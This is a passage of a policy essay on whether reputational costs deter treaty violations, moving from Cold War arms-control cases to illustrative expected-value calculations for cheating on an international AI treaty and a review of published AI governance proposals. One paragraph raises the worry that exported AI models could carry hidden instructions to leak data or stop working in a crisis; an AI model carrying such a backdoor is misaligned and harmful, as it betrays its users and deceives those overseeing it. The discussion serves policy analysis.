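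Distrust is easier to see in the nuclear negotiations. The Bush administration demanded complete, verifiable and irreversible dismantling of North Korea's nuclear programme, whereas the Agreed Framework had begun with a freeze. In 2005 North Korea agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down in 2008 over how to verify its declarations. Partners that had already seen one secret programme had good reason to insist on checks for another. But they kept negotiating, as Brewster would expect when an agreement is useless without the violator.

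The heaviest economic losses came from sanctions. The Security Council imposed its first major sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006 and made them far more severe over the next eleven years. By September 2017, according to Koch and colleagues, it was encouraging all states to stop ships suspected of carrying banned cargo. A Chinese steelmaker that gave up North Korean coal that year was obeying a ban, and would have had to do so however reliable its supplier was. South Korea closed the Kaesong industrial park in 2016 after another nuclear test and a rocket launch, saying that the park's revenue was paying for weapons. It wanted to cut off money to an enemy, and could have done so even if it trusted North Korea to honour a factory lease.

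| Case | Who knew | Effect on other agreements | How long it lasted | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | The public, from January 1984 | The United States made START conditional on removing the radar; the INF Treaty and grain sales went ahead | Until the Soviet Union agreed to remove the radar | Linkage |
| Soviet biological weapons | A few governments from 1989; the public by 1992 | No clear effect on trade, chemical, conventional or nuclear agreements | None visible | Any distrust had little effect |
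| North Korea | The public, from October 2002 | Stricter nuclear terms; economic agreements continued until sanctions ended many of them | More than a decade | Distrust on nuclear matters, sanctions elsewhere |

Bush and Thatcher responded more mildly to the Soviet biological weapons programme, the violation that threatened the most lives, than Reagan had to a half-built radar. By 1990 they wanted a great deal from Moscow and feared weakening its government, whereas Reagan's officials had begun their campaign over the radar when relations were poor and no major treaty was close to completion. The responses seem to have depended at least as much on the circumstances of the governments that discovered the violations as on the violator's record.

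### Why a state may hide another's violation

Governments that hide another state's cheating may be trying to protect the rules. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing violations does not always strengthen an agreement, contrary to the common view. A government that learns of many violations may conclude that few others take the rules seriously, and that breaking them would damage its reputation less than it had supposed. Exposing one violator can therefore reduce the reputational damage that the next one expects. Even a single exposed violation can frighten a neighbour into arming itself.

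Their model has a suspected violator, a neighbour and an enforcer that sees what the suspect does. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping the treaty leaves the neighbour 2 points better off than breaking it if the suspect is also complying, but 2 points worse off if the suspect has secretly armed. A neighbour that sees a 30 per cent chance of cheating will comply, because complying gains it 0.8 points on average (70 per cent of 2, minus 30 per cent of 2). If the enforcer publishes proof of cheating, the neighbour will arm.

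Publishing the violation is still worthwhile if the enforcer can use it to force the violator back into compliance, because the neighbour then has no reason to arm. In the model, the enforcer stays silent only when the violator would persist despite punishment and the neighbour would follow its example. Reputational costs therefore tend to disappear when they would be most useful. A violator that can withstand sanctions may also escape the distrust of bystanders, because the only government that could inform them prefers not to.

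In the online appendix to their article, Carnegie and Carson explain that silence becomes less effective with use because neighbours gradually learn from other sources. In the example above, once the neighbour thinks cheating more likely than not, silence no longer reassures it and it arms anyway. The enforcer has then lost some credibility and only delayed the neighbour's arming. The model also depends on the neighbour being uncertain about how badly the suspect wants weapons. If the neighbour knew, it could work out whether the suspect had cheated, and hiding the evidence would achieve nothing.

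When India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful, American intelligence predicted that India would go on to build weapons covertly. The State Department told its embassy in New Delhi to answer reporters in a "low-key" tone. The United States approved new economic aid and debt relief for India, while quietly leading an effort to tighten controls on nuclear exports. American officials thought they had little influence over India's decision and feared that other countries would follow India's example.

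They had similar fears about South Africa. After American sensors detected a possible nuclear test in 1979, an internal memorandum warned that publicity could damage efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Intelligence officials worried that Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil and Israel would feel freer to build or reveal weapons if they learned that South Africa had them.

Neither India nor South Africa belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, so neither was breaking it. The two cases show that a government will conceal bad news to protect an agreement, but not how often it conceals treaty violations. Krasnoyarsk fits the theory well. The ABM Treaty had only two parties, so publicizing the breach could not lead a third to copy it, and the United States could offer or withhold other agreements that Moscow wanted. The biological weapons case fits less well, because London and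 Washington were probably protecting Gorbachev and the other negotiations more than the Biological Weapons Convention.

They may also have been protecting their source. In a later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson argue that governments often withhold evidence of violations because it would reveal how they gathered their intelligence. They suggest giving the evidence to international organisations that can act on it confidentially. That may help inspectors restore compliance, but a violation can't damage a state's reputation beyond the treaty if others, such as banks and trade ministries, don't learn of it.

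### Violations as signals of threat

Even Guzman thought reputation too weak to secure compliance where national security is at stake. Andrew Blandford disagrees in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, because a violation can also make a state look like a threat. A state that breaks a security agreement draws attention to what it is doing, shows that it will not accept limits it once agreed to, and gives other states a clear occasion to act together. Besides arming and forming alliances against it, they may refuse it informal help, such as votes at the United Nations or permission to fly over their territory. Blandford expects these responses normally to hurt the state much more than exclusion from future treaties would.

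It is hard to dispute Blandford's point that a violator loses more when a neighbour doubles its army than when a fisheries agreement is delayed. But the broken promise may not have caused the neighbour's reaction, because, as he acknowledges, weapons are frightening whether or not a treaty forbids them. Evidence for his theory would have to show that a forbidden weapon provokes more opposition than the same weapon would if it were legal.

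The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk offers little support for the idea that a treaty violation leads other states to rearm and draw closer together. Reagan announced his missile defence programme in March 1983, four months before anyone in Washington knew about the radar, and American rearmament had begun even earlier. American officials did describe the radar as a threat, and in December 1985 they warned that a nationwide Soviet defence might encourage Moscow to take greater risks in a crisis. But the allies accepted that the radar was illegal without becoming more alarmed, so the violation did not bring them together.

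Russia's biological weapons programme was a far greater danger, but other states could not rally against a violation they did not know about. The United States also chose to limit its response. It had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and Roberts points out that it was not going to rebuild them in response to Russia's cheating. It saw little value in being able to retaliate in kind.

North Korea fits the theory best. The United States, Japan and South Korea strengthened their defences against it, and even China and Russia voted for sanctions. India and Pakistan, by comparison, tested nuclear weapons in 1998 but had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States imposed sanctions on both and lifted most of them in 2001, while North Korea remained under sanctions for far longer. North Korea's broken promises may explain part of the difference, but so may its repeated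 threats against its neighbours and Washington's need for Pakistan's help in Afghanistan in 2001.

Germany's rearmament after the First World War is a harder case for Blandford. Koch and colleagues describe how Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles for years while Britain and France argued about how to respond. By 1927, they write, both countries were tired of enforcing the treaty, and after Hitler came to power they agreed more often, but they agreed to do nothing. Blandford answers that a violation unites other states only if they still regard the rule as a good guide to who is dangerous, and that Versailles had lost that authority. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction unless observers can tell beforehand which rules still have authority.

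Even where the theory holds, the increase in fear may be temporary if the violator disarms or its government falls, as Russia's relations with the West after 1991 suggest.

### Exposure without consequences

Some military officers have suggested that exposure can itself deter. In 2021 General David Berger, then head of the US Marine Corps, called for "deterrence by detection", meaning that adversaries should know the United States will see whatever they do and show it to the world. He was thinking mainly of China's coast guard and maritime militia, which had kept harassing fishing boats despite the threat of conventional punishment.

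David Trachtenberg disputes this idea in a 2023 essay, reprinted in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* (Trachtenberg 2026). His main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States released an unusual amount of intelligence about Russian troops and plans in the weeks beforehand, but Vladimir Putin invaded anyway. Trachtenberg concludes that exposure will not stop a government that expects to gain more than it loses. He adds that authoritarian governments have few scruples about breaking rules.

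Like Koch and colleagues, he writes for the National Institute for Public Policy, and his outlook is hawkish. The collection supports a much larger American missile defence and includes an essay called "Why Arms Control Must Fail". A reader with more faith in treaties might choose other examples. Two supporters of deterrence by detection, one of them a retired general, cite November 2022, when the United States publicised intelligence that Iran might attack Saudi Arabia or Iraq and no attack followed. They admit that this does not guarantee success elsewhere, and Iran may never have decided to attack.

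Ukraine is also weaker evidence against exposure than Trachtenberg suggests. The United States and its allies threatened severe sanctions as well as publishing intelligence, and Putin said beforehand that he expected sanctions, so the threat of punishment failed along with exposure. Trachtenberg accepts that neither always works and that exposure can help allies unite afterwards, but he still thinks threatening more is the better answer. That would help only if the threats were believable and Putin cared enough about the losses.

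Trachtenberg also cites Krasnoyarsk, saying that exposure did nothing to stop the Soviet Union from cheating. The Soviet leadership reportedly decided to build the radar in 1979, four years before the United States found it, so exposure came too late to prevent the breach. But Soviet leaders expected the radar to be discovered and went ahead anyway, which is consistent with Iklé's argument that detection alone does not deter. Exposure did have some effect later. The United States could hardly have demanded the radar's removal without accusing Moscow of building it, and the Soviet Union gave up the site before the radar went into service.

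## How much the cost would add when an AI treaty collapses

A government that secretly breaks an AI treaty may gain a lead that nobody can reverse. If its rival catches it in time, the treaty collapses, both sides race again, and other governments trust the violator less. A simple calculation shows how much that lost trust adds to the deterrent. All its inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

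### The expected value of cheating

The calculation has five inputs:

- *p* is the chance that the rival detects the cheating in time to respond.
- *V* is the prize, meaning what the violator gains if it wins the race.
- *q* is the chance that the violator wins even after detection.
- *L* is what the violator loses from the treaty's collapse if it does not win.
- *R* is the reputational cost of a detected breach, added up over all partners.

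The letters *p* and *V* had other meanings in the earlier formula for expected reputational cost. Complying is worth zero here, so every gain or loss is relative to a treaty that survives. The expected value of cheating is

(1 − *p*)*V* + *p*[*qV* − (1 − *q*)(*L* + *R*)]

The formula assumes that a violator who escapes detection wins the prize, and that one who is detected either wins it anyway or loses both *L* and *R*. A government that cares only about these gains and losses will comply if the total is below zero.

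Calculations of this kind go back to the Cold War. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989) analysed what keeps an agreement in place when detection is unreliable and no third party enforces it.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the violator and the rival has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the cheating in time. If the rival does detect it, the violator still has a 20 per cent chance of winning the prize and an 80 per cent chance of losing 20 from the treaty's collapse, which is worth 4 on average. Leaving reputation aside, the 10 per cent chance of escaping detection adds 10 to the value of cheating and the 90 per cent chance of detection adds 3.6, for a total of 13.6.

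A reputational cost (*R*) of 5 lowers the value of cheating to 10, so the government still cheats. The violator incurs *R* only if the rival detects the breach and the violator then fails to win, which happens 72 per cent of the time. Each unit of *R* therefore reduces the value of cheating by 0.72, and *R* has to reach about 19 to deter it, nearly as much as the violator loses from the treaty's collapse.

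With a smaller prize, the same reputational cost can decide the matter:

| Prize (*V*) | Value of cheating without *R* | Value of cheating with *R* = 5 | *R* needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −3.2 | −6.8 | None |
| 55 | 1.0 | −2.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| 500 | 125.6 | 122.0 | 174.4 |

A reputational cost of 5 changes the government's decision only if the prize is worth between about 51 and about 64, where the government is close to indifferent. Below that range, fear of collapse is enough to deter cheating. Above it, the reputational cost is too small to deter cheating.

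Better detection can reduce the incentive to cheat more than a modest reputational cost does. Raising the chance of timely detection from 90 to 95 per cent lowers the value of cheating from 13.6 to 8.8, a larger drop than *R* = 5 achieves. Even certain detection would not deter this violator by itself, because the violator would still have one chance in five of winning. Cheating would then be worth 4, which a reputational cost of 5 would slightly outweigh.

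### When collapse is the greater fear

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a more elaborate example in which deterrence is much easier. Two powers pause their most advanced AI development, and if one secretly resumes and the other finds out in time, both go back to racing, with no further punishment. On Gan's scale, each power gets 2.5 from the pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 from a race. A power that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other responds in time, so a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter it.

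In Gan's example the gain from cheating is about half the loss from collapse, whereas in the calculation above the prize was five times the loss. He assumes a race carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 10 per cent under the pause. Governments with those beliefs would have good reason to keep the treaty even if nobody else cared whether they broke it. Gan presents his figures as illustrative.

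Reputation could still make such a treaty cheaper to enforce and longer-lasting. Computing power keeps growing during Gan's pause, so a secret programme would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it started when the pause began, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in. Inspectors then have less time to find the programme, and inspections frequent enough to deter it cost more. After about 19 months, they cost more than the countries gain from the treaty.

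If a detected violator in this example also suffered a reputational cost of 0.5, the necessary chance of detection would fall from 32 to 26 per cent, and the treaty could last until about month 26. But 0.5 is a third of what a country gains from the pause compared with a race. A reputational cost of 0.1 would extend the treaty by less than two months.

The threat of renewed racing is less credible when the race itself is very dangerous. Gan also considers a race with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and finds that the leading power would at first prefer to keep waiting rather than race in response to a secret advance. A violator who knew this would not fear the treaty's collapse. Other states could still trust the violator less, since that would not require anyone to build dangerous systems. However, to deter the violation, this loss of trust would have to outweigh the prize almost by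 itself.

### Winners, losers and drawn races

In the formula, *R* applies only to a violator that fails to win, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could impose its terms on governments that distrust it.

That is too strong if winning the race brings less than dominance. A state might have the best AI systems for several years and still want foreign customers, military bases and raw materials. If winners in the worked example suffered the full reputational cost after detection, *R* would need to reach 15 instead of 19. If violators that escaped timely detection also suffered it later, for example because a defector revealed the programme after the race, an *R* of 14 would be enough. An advantage that leaves a state so dependent on others is probably also worth less than 100, which would make cheating easier to deter.

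The formula may also exaggerate the role of reputation, because the violator can lose the race to its rival. A dominant rival could dictate terms to the violator however reliable the violator was, and other states might have little freedom to choose their partners. Reputation would then matter mainly if nobody won. Suppose that after detection the violator wins 20 per cent of the time, the rival wins 30 per cent and nobody wins the other half. If *R* counts only when nobody wins, it has to reach about 30 to deter. (This keeps *L* at 20, although losing to a dominant rival would surely cost more.)

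### A rough scale for *R*

Schmidt found that new treaties fell by 7.9 per cent among an abandoned treaty's remaining members, which gives a starting point for estimating *R*. Over seven years, that fall adds up to about 0.55 of one year's new agreements.

*R* also depends on how much a government values those agreements. If a year's new agreements are worth 2 on the scale where the prize is 100, *R* is about 1.1, which lowers the value of cheating from 13.6 to 12.8. For *R* to reach 19, they would have to be worth about 34, or a third of the prize.

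This estimate could be far too low because it is based on open and mostly lawful exits. Outsiders who ignored those exits might still react to years of secret AI training. Counting new ratifications also misses any tougher terms in new agreements and any damage to existing ones.

The rearmament and hostile alliances that Blandford expects could harm the violator much more than losing treaties would, but any part of that reaction that the AI system would have provoked even without a treaty counts as part of *L*.

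The estimate could also be too high. Schmidt's figure is an average over states of every size, and governments may feel unable to do without the United States or China. A great power may also care little about many of the treaties it loses. If *R* is 1.1 for an ordinary withdrawal, secret cheating would have to do about seventeen times as much damage as a withdrawal to deter a violator in the worked example. Secret cheating might plausibly do several times the damage of a lawful withdrawal, but there is no evidence for a multiple that large.

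### Penalties in current proposals

Published proposals for limiting AI mostly rely on penalties other than reputational costs. The most detailed treaty text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs and track AI chips.

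After finding a violation, the coalition's Executive Council could order more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Except in emergencies, states would first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

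Other members have a limited role in this system. Any of them can raise a concern, ask for an inspection or take Protective Actions, and all of them agree not to retaliate against a state whose Protective Actions follow the rules. However, the Executive Council initially consists of only the United States and China, and it needs consensus for its decisions and for surprise inspections. Read literally, this would let either country block a finding against itself and then tell the rest of the world that the coalition had never found it in violation.

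The draft also makes lawful withdrawal very burdensome. A state has to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. This makes sense if the aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but it may reduce the reputational cost of cheating. Even a normally honest government would have to lose those clusters to leave, including when it feared a rival. Observers would therefore learn less from its decision to hide a programme than if it had been free to withdraw.

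Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal, based partly on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a large AI data centre. A government could withdraw under such a clause without giving its rival a long lead, so observers would have more reason to condemn a government that cheated instead.

Finke gives reputation a larger role than the other proposals do. He writes that great powers unable to switch off each other's AI hardware would comply mainly because of "the reputational cost of a violation", since material penalties would be minor. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, which he considers uncertain. If reputation were the only deterrent to cheating, *R* in the worked example would have to reach about 39. But Finke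 does not seem to count renewed racing as a penalty, and it may be the largest one for a government that fears a race.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They expect states to sabotage any rival project that might bring dominance or escape human control, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. States would begin with espionage and hidden tampering, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the threat of sabotage alone might lead countries to police themselves.

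Sabotage deters by lowering *q*, the chance that the violator wins after detection. If it cut that chance from 20 to 5 per cent in the worked example, cheating would be worth −2.6 even with no reputational cost. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' emphasis on disabling the violator's project, but only if sabotage works and doesn't provoke a more harmful response.

Covert sabotage may also spare a treaty violator the reputational cost. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because some would leave few visible signs and cause little diplomatic trouble. A state that secretly disabled its rival's data centre would have reason not to announce the rival's violation, and third countries that never learned of it would go on trusting the rival.

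| Proposal | Main penalty for a detected violator | Role of third countries |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Loss of AI hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Report concerns, join sanctions, accept justified use of force |
| Finke | Lost reputation | Their trade may give reputation its value |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Sabotage | May join in sabotage; help to keep chips from terrorists and pariah states |
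| Gan | Return to racing | None |

None of these works estimates *R*. Gan's model has no term for it, and Finke relies on it without giving a figure.

### Doubtful evidence and competing accusations

An illegal AI programme would be harder to prove than the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. A satellite can show that a building uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but the chips inside may be running permitted services for customers. Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance would probably require cameras, inspectors and monitoring devices on the chips. Forbidden research could be even harder to find, because a few scientists might be able to do it on ordinary computers.

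The injured power can resume racing based on secret intelligence, but a trade ministry in Brazil or Indonesia has to judge from what the two powers choose to publish.

Weak evidence also exposes innocent states to false accusations. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, compared the expected values of cheating and complying when an inspector can miss violations or accuse innocent states. An inspector who requires less evidence before making an accusation misses fewer violations but accuses more innocent states. Only a better inspection system can reduce both errors at once. They also assumed that an accused government would rather have cheated than complied.

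This changes the worked example, because complying is no longer worth zero. Suppose an innocent government has a 10 per cent chance of a false accusation that ends the treaty, and that it then loses the race and suffers the same reputational cost as a real violator. *R* now has to reach about 25 instead of 19 to deter cheating. If the chance of a false accusation is 30 per cent, it has to reach about 47. A large reputational cost is therefore much less useful as a deterrent when observers can't tell falsely accused governments from real violators.

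Observers must also decide who ended the treaty. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania. NATO governments had endorsed the American accusation, while China criticised the American withdrawal. Critics could blame Russia for its cheating or the United States for its formal exit.

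The same could happen after an AI violation. The injured power would have to resume training large systems quickly, perhaps before most governments had seen any evidence. The violator could say that its rival had invented the charge to escape the limits. If half of the violator's partners believed this, it would avoid about half of *R*, and the injured power would lose trust although it had done nothing wrong. Fearing this, the injured power might delay its accusation or resume training in secret.

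### Few rivals and many dependants

An AI treaty may have only two members that matter. The withdrawals Schmidt studied hurt relations mainly with the treaty's other members. In a treaty between the United States and China, the only other member would already be racing against the violator and might have few new agreements to deny it, so nearly all of *R* would have to come from states outside the treaty.

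Many of those states may depend on the violator. If only two countries offer the most capable AI models, a government that distrusts one can switch only to the other, and moving hospitals, banks and ministries to a new system could take years. A country that wants advanced chips or access to a very large market may sign the next agreement even if it doubts its partner's honesty. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that having AI chips may come to define national power, which would give chip-rich states still more influence over those that need to rent or buy computing power.

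The violator may also depend on other states. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and that a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. A violator that relied on such suppliers could fall behind in the AI race if they refused to sell. They might refuse in order to punish it, to slow it down, or because they no longer believed its assurances about how it would use the chips. Only the last reason would make the loss a reputational cost, but the violator would lose the same supplies in all three cases.

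A state that broke an AI treaty could also lose exports of its AI models. Buyers cannot easily check whether a model contains a hidden instruction to leak data or stop working in a crisis, and they would have reason to worry about models from a country whose government had deceived inspectors about its data centres. Distrust could spread from the treaty to exports even on Downs and Jones's narrow account of reputation, because the promise to obey the treaty and the promise not to tamper with exported models both concern AI, and both are tempting to break in a conflict between great powers. The loss could be large if foreign customers had a good alternative.

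A leader who expects to win soon will give these losses little weight. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. If a leader accepts this timetable and looks only two years ahead, a reputational cost of 19 spread evenly over seven years would count as about 5.4. The same leader may also believe that the old economy will matter little afterwards, which reduces *R* further. A leader who expects AI to progress slowly will care more about future trade and see less to gain from cheating.

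### Raising the cost

An independent body with its own inspectors could convince more governments that a true accusation is true, provided neither great power could veto the publication of its findings. If 30 per cent of partners would believe the rival's unsupported accusation and 80 per cent would believe the body's finding, a reputational cost of 5 would rise to about 13. That is still below the 19 needed in the worked example, but it would deter a violator with less to gain.

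The body Scher and colleagues propose does not have this independence. The Executive Council appoints and can dismiss its director, and either power can veto its decisions. To create a stronger body, both powers would have to let outsiders see the laboratories and intelligence sources they most want to hide. A body without that access might have to report that the evidence was inconclusive, and a guilty government would quote the report in its defence. It could also wrongly accuse an innocent state, and that mistake would do more damage because people trusted the body. The injured power could not safely wait months for a ruling, although a finding made after the race had resumed could still settle who was to blame.

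A state that joins a larger treaty makes its promise to more states. If the members in Schmidt's study reacted because the exiting state had let them down, a treaty with a hundred members should produce a larger response than one with two. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join, and would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

But states without advanced AI give up little by accepting a cap on training, and may not feel much harmed when someone else exceeds it. Many would have joined to get chips from one of the two great powers, and would be reluctant to offend that power later. A treaty with many members also creates more sites to inspect and more ways for sensitive technical information to leak. If the great powers keep every important decision to themselves, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, other members may see a breach as a dispute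 between those two powers.

Members could also agree on penalties in advance, such as suspending trade preferences or chip sales after a finding of cheating. These penalties are a form of linkage, so they don't depend on anyone changing their opinion of the violator. If *R* were 5 in the worked example, linked penalties worth another 14 would be enough to deter cheating. But as the earlier example of two linked treaties showed, a large enough temptation can then end the stable agreement along with the fragile one.

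Existing promises may prevent some states from joining in. *First They Came for the Others* (2026) models an aggressor that may attack two countries in turn. Before attacking the first, it can sign a non-aggression treaty with the second, which would then face a penalty for breaking the treaty if it helped the victim. The second country also feels safer and has less reason to help. The non-aggression treaty can therefore make aggression more likely. A collective-defence treaty has the opposite effect, because the second country faces the penalty if it stays out.

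The model is about war, but the reasoning applies to sanctions. Suppose that joining sanctions against a country that violated the AI treaty would do a state 4 units of harm and spare it 5 units of future harm. If the state has a trade agreement with the violator that forbids sanctions, and breaching it would do 2 units of harm, joining does 6 units of harm against 5 for staying out, so it stays out. If it has instead promised to enforce the AI treaty, and breaking that promise would do 2 units of harm, staying out does 7 units of harm against 4 for joining, so it joins. An AI treaty that relied on linked penalties would therefore need its members' other agreements to include an exception allowing those penalties. A great power could try to secure its partners' neutrality before it cheated by offering them trade agreements that forbid sanctions.

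The powers could make a penalty more automatic by placing some of their AI hardware in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it after a violation. Scher and colleagues mention this as a way to discourage withdrawal, along with switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but their draft includes neither. Losing the hardware would hurt the violator immediately and reduce its chance of winning the race, even if other states still considered it reliable. But the host could seize the chips after a false accusation or under pressure from the other power, so each side would have to trust the host more than it trusted its rival.
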